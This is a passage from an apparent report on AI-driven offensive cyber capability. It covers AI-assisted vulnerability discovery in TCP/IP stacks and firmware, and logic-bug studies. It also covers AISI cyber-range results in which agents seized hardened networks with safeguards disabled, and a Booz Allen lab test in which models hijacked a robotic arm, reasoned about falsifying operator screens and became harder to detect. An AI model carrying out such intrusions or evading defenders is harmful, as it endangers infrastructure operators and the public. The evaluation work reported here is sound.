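Forescout then tried the same approach on software that matters directly to industrial equipment, the TCP/IP stack. This is the part of a device's software that assembles and unpacks network messages. It processes a message before any password check, so anyone who can send the device a message may be able to exploit a flaw in it. Controller makers often use a stack written by someone else, so one mistake can appear in hundreds of products. Such flaws are still found even in the Windows stack, which Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) lists among the components in which an AI system helped the company's researchers find 16 new vulnerabilities.

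Forescout's *Finding Critical Infrastructure Bugs with Off-the-Shelf AI*, published on November 12, 2026, covers ten stacks. Seven came from the company's earlier research, according to *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* (Geller, 2026). That research, described in Forescout's *Project Memoria*, took 18 months and found 97 vulnerabilities in 14 stacks. Dos Santos (2023), who leads research at Forescout, lists its methods as coverage-guided fuzzing and a manual search for variations on earlier mistakes. The manual search worked because programmers who had never met kept making the same errors, and Forescout's *Project Memoria lookback report* described bugs as "almost predictable".

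The researchers used records from their earlier investigations to create 32 scanning rules, which they reviewed and refined. According to Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices*, code scanners then flagged every place that matched a rule, such as code that copies more data than a buffer can hold. Agents built on Claude models examined whether an attacker could reach and exploit the flagged code. The system then tried to run the software and produce a test that triggered the problem, and the researchers could step in to guide it.

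This produced 362 raw findings, or 312 without duplicates. Testing and review confirmed 99 as real vulnerabilities, of which 66 were previously unknown and 33 were already on record. The researchers compared the findings with 82 known flaws.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision: the share of candidates that were real | 99 ÷ 312 | about 32% |
| Recall: the share of known flaws that the system found again | 33 ÷ 82 | about 40% |
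| Model cost per confirmed flaw | $1,200 to $2,300 ÷ 99 | about $12 to $23 |
| Model cost per previously unknown flaw | $1,200 to $2,300 ÷ 66 | about $18 to $35 |

Infosecurity Magazine gives a much lower cost of $2.58 per finding. That figure is the $935 cost of automated code inspection divided by the 362 raw findings, nearly three-quarters of which were duplicates or never confirmed. It also excludes the cost of the tests that ran the software.

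The 32% precision from Forescout can't be compared directly with the 90.8% for Mythos Preview, because Forescout counted every candidate, while the Mythos figure covers only those that Anthropic sent out for review.

The recall figure probably overstates the system's ability to find unknown flaws. The rules came from records of earlier investigations, most of the stacks were the same, and the models may have read published descriptions of the old flaws during training. If the system did catch unknown flaws at the same 40% rate, the 66 it found would be part of a total of about 165, and roughly 100 would remain in those ten stacks. This is only a rough estimate, but a maker that repairs everything on Forescout's list can't assume its stack is free of flaws. An attacker using different rules might well find others.

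Forescout compared the 90 hours this work took with about nine months of manual analysis in Project Memoria. Automated analysis took only about 10 of those hours, and validating the results took the other 80. At an assumed $100 an hour, one person's validation would cost $8,000, several times the bill for the models. The 90 hours also exclude the time spent building the system, which involved developing the rules, preparing environments in which the software could run, and refining the agents' instructions. The new system also started with knowledge of recurring mistakes that Project Memoria had to discover. Forescout did save time, but a newcomer without its records would probably need more than 90 hours. Dos Santos told Infosecurity Magazine that AI had compressed the work of expert researchers without making them unnecessary.

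Just over half of the 66 new flaws received a high or critical severity rating, though the research did not involve breaking into a working plant. Forescout reported 54 of the flaws to developers because it believed they still affected the latest versions. Siemens has identified affected controllers in three of its building automation product lines. The maker of another affected product, a discontinued wireless access point, no longer existed.

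### Why compiled software is harder to examine

The maker of the town's gateway probably doesn't publish its source code. It ships the software in compiled form, as instructions for a processor, and compiling removes most of what helps a reader understand the code. For example, a programmer might have labeled the number 5 "stop level" in the source code of the pump's controller and added a comment explaining why it was chosen, but the compiled version may contain only the number at some location in memory.

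A decompiler reconstructs something resembling source code from a program's compiled instructions, but it has to guess at some details. If it guesses that a 256-byte buffer holds only 64 bytes, a model reading the result may report an overflow that can't happen. In Forescout's study, according to Help Net Security, automated inspection of compiled targets cost about six times as much as inspection of source code and took about twice as long. These increases are unlikely to stop an attacker. Inspecting the source code of all ten stacks cost less than $1,000, so six times as much would still be less than $6,000.

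Testing may be the bigger obstacle. Firmware, the software built into a device, is written for a particular chip, radio or sensor. Researchers who don't want to buy every device run the firmware in an emulator, a program that imitates the hardware. If the emulator returns the wrong value for a sensor reading, the firmware may stop long before it reaches the suspect code.

According to a press release from Finite State, a product security company, its researchers used language models to examine 35 firmware images, including some from industrial controllers. Initial sorting left 802 suspected flaws that might let an attacker inject commands or code. The researchers could demonstrate 68 of them, or about 8%. Some of the other 734 may be real flaws that wouldn't run under emulation, but the 802 figure alone would badly mislead a plant manager judging the danger or a manufacturer deciding what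 to repair.

### Memory errors and logic flaws

Forescout's system did best at finding memory errors in code that processes network traffic. It had more trouble with logic or design flaws, such as numbers that were supposed to be random but were predictable. For example, a TCP/IP stack chooses a starting number for each connection, and an attacker who can guess it may be able to interfere with the connection. A stack that chooses these numbers by counting upward will still pass every ordinary test, because nothing crashes and the messages arrive. A reviewer will notice the flaw only if they know the number was meant to be hard to guess.

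No program should write past the end of a buffer, so the same sanitizer can check a video player and the software that runs a water pump. No such universal rule exists for logic flaws. If the town's controller accepts a stop level of 7 meters for a tank that is 6 meters deep, it breaks no general rule, and only someone who knows the tank's depth can recognize the error. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) says that logic bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

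Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software in the months up to February 2026. According to ETN's Finnish report, *Claude on omatoimisesti löytänyt yli 500 haavoittuvuutta avoimesta lähdekoodista*, Anthropic limited the search to memory errors because they are relatively easy to verify. AI systems' apparent tendency to find memory errors is therefore partly due to people choosing to search for them.

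Anthropic's logic bug study tried to separate the difficulty of knowing the rule from the difficulty of finding where a program breaks it. The researchers took 21 known logic bugs from four open-source projects and gave Claude Mythos 5 the unpatched code. In half of the trials they also told it the rule that the program was supposed to follow. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) gives the results for four methods:

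| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| An agent reviews the code and tests its guesses | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| The model tries to write an informal proof that the code is correct | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Fuzzing with help from the model | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution, which works out mathematically which inputs lead where | 0 | 2 confirmed by the engine |

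When given the rule, the model found nearly every violation by reading and reasoning about the code. The hard part was working out the rule from the code. Fuzzing barely improved with the rule, which is consistent with the idea that fuzzers miss these violations mainly because they don't cause crashes.

Newer models are much better at inferring rules they haven't been told. Without being given the rules, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs by code review, Claude Opus 4.5 found five, and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. The models could have remembered some of these bugs from their training data. When the researchers asked about the bugs without showing any code, Opus 5 and later models recalled most of those disclosed through 2024. But there were nine bugs that no model recognized, and of these Mythos 5.2 found five, Opus 4.5 found one, and Sonnet 4.5 found none. Training data therefore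 probably inflated the newer models' totals, but it doesn't account for all of the improvement.

The researchers also found new logic flaws in software that people rely on for security. One was in the firmware update process of Caliptra, a design for the part of a chip that checks whether other software is trustworthy. The flaw could have let unverified firmware run. An ordinary crash test would not have flagged this, because running firmware is normal behavior for the chip.

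Mathematical proof is another way to look for such flaws. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found long-missed bugs along the way. Amazon's Project C2 also uses mathematical logic and has found about 800 bugs in 22 open-source projects, according to iTnews' *AWS unveils new software bug finder*. An Amazon executive said Project C2 finds things that language models don't. A proof can cover every possible input, which testing cannot do, but it needs a statement of what to prove. Project C2's users provide a sentence or two about the kind of bug they want to find.

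### What this means for finding new classes

A search that starts from 32 rules about past mistakes will mostly find more of the same mistakes. Forescout's system was built for levels 1 and 2 of the five levels, and it did well there. Level 5 discoveries are hard for such a system because no rule flags the code, which the designers all thought was fine, and no sanitizer reports an error when the test runs. Mozilla's experience with Mythos Preview is consistent with this. Epoch AI reports that Mozilla considered the model as good as elite security researchers, but that it didn't uncover entirely new classes of vulnerabilities.

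These searches could miss attacks like NatJack, which a person discovered. Network address translation (NAT) lets many devices share one internet address by keeping a table of their connections. Malcolm Stagg spent several years examining the assumption that devices sharing a table can trust one another. Synack's *New NatJack Research Exposes Design Weaknesses Across Major NAT Implementations* (2026) describes how a hostile device can exploit that trust to hijack its neighbors' connections. The problem appeared in Windows, Linux and macOS, whose makers had written their code independently. Synack argues that conventional scanning may not detect the problem and credits human creativity with finding it. Synack has a commercial interest in that argument because it sells testing by people as well as by AI, but it is hard to see which of Forescout's steps would have caught NatJack.

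Help Net Security's *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning* (2026) reports that Anthropic had Claude search 25 open-source projects for places where the design exposed more than it needed to. Claude found 94 combinations of settings that silently switched off a security control. In four unrelated projects, an administrator could block a computer by name, but the block stopped working if another setting had turned off name lookups. The server then compared the name with a numerical address, found no match, and let the computer in. This mistake causes no crash and recurs across independent products, but it isn't a new class of flaw, since settings that undermine each other are an old problem. The researchers had also decided beforehand which three types of exposure Claude should look for. Kettle similarly had to narrow his question before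 a model came up with his unpublished technique. For now, people still seem to provide much of the guidance that models need to find design flaws, though the rise from one logic bug to 15 suggests that models may not need that help for long.

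## Can AI agents find and carry out attacks that nobody laid out for them?

An exploit for the town's remote access gateway would get an intruder onto one machine. To reach the pump, the intruder would still have to explore the network, obtain passwords, take over more machines and recover whenever a step failed. Researchers test whether AI agents can do all of this on a cyber range, a simulated network built for practicing or testing attacks and defenses. Until recently, the best-known results came from ranges whose designers had deliberately built in a path to the target.

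### The Last Ones

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, built a cyber range called The Last Ones. It simulates a 32-step attack on a small company's office network, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to finish it.

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026 and averaged 22 steps across all ten, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The three full runs raise that average, so the seven failed runs must have averaged only about 18 steps. That is not far above the average of 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, but Mythos Preview sometimes got past whatever stopped the other runs.

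The network was an easy target because the agent started with access to it, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside, but was not sure whether it could attack well-defended ones. However, the model was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so a higher limit would probably have helped.

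In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower, AISI's range with industrial equipment.

### What ten attempts can show

Three successes in ten attempts suggest a success rate of 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 7% to 65%, so the model might usually fail or usually succeed. A model that succeeds 7% of the time would still get three or more successes in about one of every 40 sets of ten attempts, and a model that succeeds 65% of the time would get three or fewer about as often.

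For 6 of 10, the interval runs from about 26% to 88%, so the two intervals overlap heavily. If both checkpoints had a true success rate of 45%, their results would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time by chance. The newer checkpoint was probably better, since it also finished a range that the older one could not, but the scores on The Last Ones are weak evidence of that.

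The exact success rate matters less if an attacker can try again. With a 30% success rate, ten independent attempts have a 97% chance of producing at least one success. With a 7% rate, the chance is still about 52%. An unreliable agent can therefore be enough for an attacker whose failures go unnoticed, but on a monitored network each failed attempt risks detection.

### Cyber time horizons

AISI also tracks progress with a larger set of shorter tasks. In each one, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system, for example by working out what a compiled program does. AISI rates each task by the time a human expert would need, then estimates the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time. It calls this length the model's cyber time horizon. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of 16 minutes of expert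 time.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. An eight-month doubling time would nearly triple the horizon in a year, while a 4.7-month doubling time would increase it nearly sixfold, for example from 16 minutes to about an hour and a half.

The estimate is based on a small number of models, but it doesn't depend heavily on any one of them. When AISI left out one model at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results from METR, a nonprofit that measures time horizons for software engineering in general, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months over a similar period. The human times are less certain, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest.

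Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted, and the task set could no longer measure them properly. To find a model's 80% point, AISI needs tasks long enough that the model starts to fail. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five on every attempt, and also the sixth after AISI lifted the token limit.

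AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens per task was already lowering the scores. The limit lets AISI compare new models with old ones, but it is a fortieth of what AISI allowed on The Last Ones. Without it, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. A 4.7-month doubling time is therefore a reasonable description of progress up to early 2026, but weak evidence of the pace since then.

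### Zero Energy

AISI responded by building harder ranges. The hardest so far is Zero Energy, which took five months to design, build and secure. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that the network has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted attack route. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* relays a second-hand report that the NCSC's review did not find a complete route to the goal.

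The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It uses Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing the accounts and permissions of Windows computers. Three separate installations, known as forests, serve the corporate side, network management and research. This separation is meant to keep an intruder who takes over one forest from controlling the others. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* lists further protections, including a workstation reserved for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that monitors each computer for malicious activity.

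Each agent started on a machine running Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with security testing tools. The agent could reach the network but had no account on it and no internet access. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows computers in the research forest and prove it by recovering the hash of the main administrator's password. A hash is a scrambled form of a password that a computer stores instead of the password itself. AISI gave the agents this objective and no further guidance.

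| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. This run is the source of the five-hour figure in several headlines. The median run took almost three times as long. It used 73.1 million tokens, less than the 100 million that AISI allowed on The Last Ones, so the success on a harder network didn't come from a bigger token budget.

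Twelve successes in twelve runs are much more informative than three in ten. A model with a true success rate of 74% would succeed in all twelve runs only about one time in 40, so the 95% interval runs from about 74% to 100%. For GPT-6 Astra's eleven successes in eleven runs, the interval starts at about 72%. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure problem. Even if that run counted as a failure, the interval would start above 61%.

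These intervals describe only how reliably the models can break into Zero Energy. All 23 successful runs attacked that network, so AISI has a sample of one for estimating what share of hardened networks the models could break into. A few runs on each of twelve different networks would have been better evidence of that share than twelve runs on one, though building those networks at five months each would take years.

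The result surprised AISI, which built the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

### Original research by the agents

According to the technical report, as quoted by Help Net Security, the agents "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and built or repaired their own tools. They also combined what they had learned on different systems and drew on knowledge of network protocols, cryptography and operating system internals. AISI had not seen this kind of behavior on any of its earlier ranges.

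In the imaginary town, an agent working this way might notice that the gateway responds slightly differently to two kinds of login request. It would guess at the reason, send more requests to check the guess, and write a small program to exploit the difference. An agent that only tried published exploits would fail if the town had kept the gateway up to date.

On the five-level novelty scale, Zero Energy is good evidence for level 3, a new chain of known weaknesses. Nobody had written down a route through this network, and the agents found one. Some of their steps may rank higher, since Help Net Security also reports that they devised new techniques to get past obstacles. But level 4 requires a technique to work on unrelated products, which success on one network can't establish, and solving a series of problems inside one company's network falls well short of level 5.

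An original way of working can still produce a familiar result. A researcher can form a hypothesis, test it carefully and find a type of flaw that has been in textbooks since the 1990s. AISI's description is mostly about how the agents worked, which may matter more to a company defending its network than whether the techniques were new. Defenders often rely on attackers reusing known tools, which security software can recognize. An agent that writes its own tools for each target weakens that approach even if the flaws are ordinary.

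A model can reach OpenAI's Critical threshold by producing zero-day exploits or by devising and carrying out "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" from only a high-level goal. Zero Energy comes close to testing the second ability directly. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical when it launched the model in November, and AISI said its results supported that rating for both Astra models.

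### How Zero Energy differed from a real network

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off. The results therefore show what someone could do if they got around GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards or had an equally capable model without any. What an ordinary customer could do remains untested, because the safeguards are meant to block this kind of help in public use. The NCSC expects open-weight models to reach a comparable level during 2027.

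The most important simplification was that no security team, human or AI, was investigating alerts or shutting the agent out, although the network's computers had automated protection. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, as saying that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. According to Diario TI, Haigh also said that such attacks would be detectable, but that detection helps only if defenders react in time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours, roughly as long as an office is unattended if staff leave at six in the evening and return at nine in the morning.

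Alias Robotics, a security company, has proposed a test that would address this, called a Dynamic Cyber Range, in which an attacking AI and a defending AI work at the same time. The company's paper *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* argues that static tests severely underestimate the real risk, partly because advanced models now solve more than 75% of them. The company is promoting its own approach, and its argument is only partly convincing. A test that every model passes does hide the differences between models, but a range with no active defender could just as easily overstate how well an attack would go. The results of a dynamic range also depend on the defending AI, since a poor one would make any attacker look strong.

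Three technical conditions also helped the agents:

- AISI turned off a group of Windows protections because they didn't work well on simulated computers. One of them, Credential Guard, is designed to make stored password hashes harder to steal, and a password hash was what the agents were after.
- The computers had only security updates from before September 2026, although AISI ran the GPT-6.2 Astra tests from November 10 to 13. A company that had installed its fall updates might have closed some of the gaps.
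- A router was misconfigured. The agents could make their connections look as if they came from inside the network, and so reach protected internal servers directly. AISI had intended them to break into the company's outward-facing machines first.

Mathur quotes AISI's explanation that, because of the router mistake, the models unintentionally began from "a position of assumed compromise", though still without any login credentials. Zero Energy therefore doesn't show that the models could have broken in from outside. AISI plans to strengthen the network's isolation and test starting positions both outside and inside the network.

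But the mistake was also a real security flaw that nobody had planted. Experts from AISI, SpecterOps and the NCSC had worked on the design and still missed it. Real networks contain similar errors, including the forgotten modems that exposed American water utilities in the summer of 2026. The network is therefore no less realistic because of the mistake, although it is a worse test of Zero Energy's intended design.

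Other differences probably made the test harder than a real attack. Zero Energy had no employees to trick and no old, half-forgotten systems. It also had no cloud services, which most companies now use, though it is unclear whether those would have helped or hindered an attacker. Haigh noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks without human help. The advice in NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) starts with reducing what any capable attacker can reach.

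AISI regards the results as a minimum. A better harness, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could all improve them. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a skilled human attacker, which may be the most relevant case for infrastructure, since a group that wants to attack a power company is unlikely to leave an agent unsupervised.

### From an office network to a plant

Zero Energy is an office network with a research department and, despite its name, has nothing to do with power stations. A success there corresponds to taking over the business networks at levels 4 and 5 of the Purdue model.

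How much further the agent could get would depend on how the plant had set up its accounts. The engineering computers at level 3 and the operator stations at level 2 usually run Windows too. Suppose the town's engineer uses the same account for email and for the computer that programs the PLC. An agent with administrative control of the office accounts could take over that account and, if the network let it connect to the computer, open the PLC's programming software, the kind of tool the Iranian-affiliated group used.

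Giving a plant's control network its own set of accounts is good practice, but it protects less than it seemed to a year ago if the network still carries traffic in both directions. The research forest in Zero Energy was also separate, and the agents took control of it in every completed run. A unidirectional gateway that only lets data out of the control network still blocks commands from the office, however many passwords an agent has collected.

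The agents' reliance on trial and error might also work less well in a plant. A failed experiment on an office network usually wastes some time and a few tokens, but an experiment on a live PLC could stop the pump, and the town would notice the drop in water pressure. An agent that needs many attempts to learn how a system behaves would risk being detected early or causing a disruption before it was ready. Even after taking over the engineer's computer, it would still need to understand the process well enough to choose a harmful change. Zero Energy did not test whether agents could overcome either of these difficulties.

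### Where strong models still fail

In the consulting firm Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index, nine frontier models all missed a real, previously unseen flaw in a large software library. This result seems at first to conflict with Zero Energy, because an agent that can do original research on a hardened network should be able to find a flaw in a library.

One possible explanation is that abilities differ greatly between generations of models, so a result from one generation can be badly out of date for the next. On the same range, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. Irregular also found a large, though less dramatic, gap between the two models on both FrontierCyber and CyScenarioBench. On CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can carry an attack from start to finish and recover from failures, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%.

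The other explanation is that the tasks are different. An agent attacking a network can use any route that works, and it gets feedback along the way. For example, it learns whether a password opens an account, which helps it decide what to try next. An agent looking for one particular flaw in a large library gets almost no feedback until it reaches the right few lines of code.

Scoring also matters, because a test built around one flaw can make a model look nearly useless when it would be dangerous in practice. Suppose a library contains ten exploitable flaws, and a model has an independent 20% chance of finding each one. It has an 89% chance of finding at least one, which is all an attacker needs, but only a 20% chance of finding the one a tester has in mind. Nine such models would all miss that flaw about 13% of the time. Forescout's system similarly found dozens of new flaws while missing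 most of the known ones.

Both explanations probably contribute. The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra can't be due to the task, because AISI gave them the same one. But GPT-6 Astra, the newer model, still failed all of Irregular's top-tier challenges, as GPT-5.6 Sol had. Nine models missing one flaw is little reassurance for a company that makes industrial controllers. The company also has no reason to expect a current model to find every flaw in its products, whether the company or an attacker is running it.

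### A new attack on lattice encryption

The HTTP Terminator, an AI system, contributed to Shared-Parser Confusion, which may be a new class of vulnerability. A very different possible example came on November 30, 2026, when Anthropic released a set of cryptography papers. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) describes one that presents a new attack on lattice-based encryption. Anthropic said the papers were part of its effort to evaluate its AI models.

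A lattice is a regular grid of points, and the grids used in encryption can have a great many dimensions. Lattice-based methods protect information with problems about these grids that seem too hard for any computer to solve. Cryptographers value these methods because they are thought to withstand quantum computers, which could in theory break older methods such as RSA. With Anthropic's attack, a large enough quantum computer could break one lattice-based method. An independent researcher who reviewed the work told NPR that the result was surprising "as a theoretical matter".

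Nobody will be able to use the attack, because the quantum computer it requires would need many more atoms than the observable universe contains, according to the three independent researchers who spoke to NPR. The attack doesn't affect RSA, and a fairly simple change could protect closely related lattice-based methods.

This makes the attack hard to place on the novelty scale. It challenges an assumption that experts held, as is typical of level 5. But level 5 also requires that unrelated products turn out to have the flaw, and no product is less secure in practice because of this paper. Shared-Parser Confusion is the stronger candidate for a new class because it concerns server software that people use.

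A group of cryptographers responding to Anthropic's findings recommended combining encryption methods that rest on different mathematical foundations, and designing systems so that any one method can be replaced quickly. Replacing a method quickly would be hard in a plant for the same reasons that patching is slow there.

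## What happens when AI is tested against industrial equipment?

An AI agent that takes over an office network does not necessarily control any industrial equipment. Four tests in 2025 and 2026 brought AI models closer to that equipment. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a simulated control system, and Booz Allen, the consulting firm behind the Cyber Weapon Index, built a miniature factory in a lab. Forescout gave a model one real controller to break into. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government research laboratory, worked with Anthropic to emulate attacks on a model of a water treatment plant. The AI models got results in all four tests, but some targets were much easier than others, and some models had far more help from people.

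### Cooling Tower

Cooling Tower is AISI's cyber range for attacks on operational technology. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes it as a simulation of an industrial control system. The agent starts inside an undefended network, as it does on The Last Ones, AISI's office-network range.

Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete the Cooling Tower range in April 2026. AISI said the model got stuck in the range's IT sections, so the failure did not necessarily mean it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The result was still mildly good news for any plant that keeps its controllers behind an office network, because a real intruder would have to get through similar IT systems first.

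About a month later, in May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint, a later version of the same model, had solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. So few attempts leave some doubt about how much the model had improved. If the earlier version also had ten attempts and the two versions were equally good, all three successes would go to the newer one by luck about one time in ten. The newer version also did better on The Last Ones, so the improvement is probably real.

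Together, the two results suggest that the industrial steps were not the main obstacle for Mythos Preview, because once a version of the model could get through the IT sections, it could sometimes finish the rest. But testers can restart a simulation after an agent sends a controller a damaging command, whereas a real controller may never start again, as Forescout later discovered.

### Booz Allen's miniature factory

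Booz Allen tested AI models on real machinery in October 2026. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* describes an isolated laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, that stood in for a manufacturing plant. It had hundreds of IT and OT devices, including real controllers, a SCADA platform, a motor drive, sensors and a robotic arm. The equipment came from several manufacturers, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026). The network had corporate, intermediate and production zones, much like the levels of the Purdue model.

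The company used two advanced models from leading developers and declined to name them. Its staff told the models which parts of the network were in scope. InfoCom reports that the staff also gave general directions, while Help Net Security reports that they gave only the scope. Both outlets say the models had no source code, engineering documents or guidance on industrial systems.

The models met all eight objectives Booz Allen set. They mapped the network, matched equipment to known weaknesses, wrote working exploits and crossed into the systems that run production. In the last test, an agent took a few minutes to find the robotic arm, take administrative control of it, work out its protected zones and limits of movement, and move it.

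The models met all eight objectives, but not every attempt succeeded. In one run, for example, a model couldn't start a motor remotely because a setting reserved control for people at the machine. The count of objectives met doesn't show how often each attack worked, which a company would want to know when judging its risk.

The most widely quoted figure also comes from a single run, in which a model got from the network's perimeter to the control zone in just over 16 minutes. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, says the run started from a perimeter compromise, so the 16 minutes probably exclude the time an attacker would need to breach the perimeter. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, AISI's hardened office network, took nearly sixty times as long. The models may have differed, but the difference in targets probably explains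 most of the gap. In Booz Allen's laboratory, the models mostly used default passwords and the devices' own protocols, which often don't check who is sending a command.

The target's weakness also explains how models can miss an unseen flaw in a software library, as nine did in the Cyber Weapon Index, yet quickly take over a factory that leaves its controllers open. They don't need to find an unseen flaw there if they have the right default password.

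The models' ability to recover from mistakes is more impressive than their speed. In the SCADA test, a model altered the wrong version of the operator's screen and noticed that the displays had not changed. It then found out which version the control room was using, corrected its work and took over the whole screen. A fixed script would probably have stopped after altering the wrong version.

The same model found that one SCADA gateway had open connections to 14 industrial devices, including every PLC the model had identified. The devices already trusted the gateway, so whoever controlled it could send commands to all of them. Likewise, in the imaginary town, an attacker who took over the one server that communicates with all thirty pumping sites would not need to break into each site separately.

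According to Help Net Security, the model recognized that it could command the controllers and "make the operator screens lie." Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running*, an opinion piece, points out that the model was inferring this capability and that the test didn't show false measurements deceiving a real operator. It adds that a factory that can't trust its temperature readings or inspection records after an intrusion may be unable to sell what it made in the meantime, even if no machinery is broken and every part is good.

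Another model examined a protective relay, a device that trips a circuit breaker when it senses an electrical fault. The relay repeatedly tried to contact another device but got no response. The model labeled the relay safety-critical and worked out how an attacker might impersonate the missing device. Help Net Security describes this as a path that could lead to control under the right conditions, not as a demonstrated ability to trip a breaker.

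Firewalls, segmentation and security software on individual computers delayed the models or flagged unusual activity, and one controller at first rejected a stop command. The models often responded by changing methods or finding another route. InfoCom reports that they became harder to detect once they used the devices' own protocols and connections the network already trusted, presumably because this traffic resembles an engineer's ordinary work.

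It is less clear how independently the models acted. Help Net Security reports that they paused for human approval before anything physical happened. InfoCom and Eurasia Review both report a stricter rule, that a person also approved every exploit. The ideas still came from the models, since people approved the steps but didn't suggest them. But because of this oversight, the test can't show how often an unsupervised agent would have damaged something by mistake.

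Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the subject, and its *Cyber-Physical Defense Operations* promotes the Chantilly laboratory alongside the company's security monitoring services. The company also chose the objectives and built the environment, and outsiders can't repeat the test without knowing which models it used. These are good reasons to want a replication, but the central result is plausible. For years, people have taken over controllers that had default passwords, and the American water utilities attacked in 2026 had similar weaknesses. According to InfoCom, Booz Allen calls the findings preliminary and says that the effects at a real site would depend on its design, its mechanical safeguards and the attacker's access.

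### Plans without equipment

Booz Allen's models worked on a functioning network, whereas the cybersecurity company Frenos tested models on planning attacks from information that its researchers supplied. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that Frenos tested ten models on attacks against water and power systems. The three best commercial models produced workable plans in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts. The best open-weight model from outside the United States did so in 36.2% of attempts, and the best American open-weight model in only 5.2%.

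Those percentages measure planning, and Frenos stressed that it had not shown models choosing targets or carrying out attacks without human direction. Some of the plans left out critical steps or assumed access that the attacker didn't have. A model that only writes a plan gets no feedback to reveal such mistakes. Booz Allen's model made a similar mistake when it altered the wrong screen, but it could detect from the displays that it had failed. A 90% planning score could therefore overstate what a model would achieve on a real network, where some of its assumptions would be false. The score could also understate what the model would achieve, because an agent on a real network can correct a bad plan as it goes.

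### Forescout's attempt to adapt an exploit

In an experiment published in September 2026, Forescout set out to use a software flaw to make a PLC run code that its maker never intended. This is harder than giving devices commands that they were built to accept, which is mostly what Booz Allen's models did.

Forescout already had a working exploit for one PLC made by WAGO. The exploit used a buffer overflow in the Nucleus TCP/IP stack and needed no password. Forescout wanted to find out whether AI could adapt it to a similar WAGO controller with the same flaw. This is difficult because the exploit depends on the exact layout of the controller's memory, which differs between PLC models. The researchers had no source code for the second controller and no debugger to let them watch its memory while it ran.

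A researcher worked through the problem with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent had the old exploit, the second controller's firmware, tools for analyzing compiled software and a live PLC to test on.

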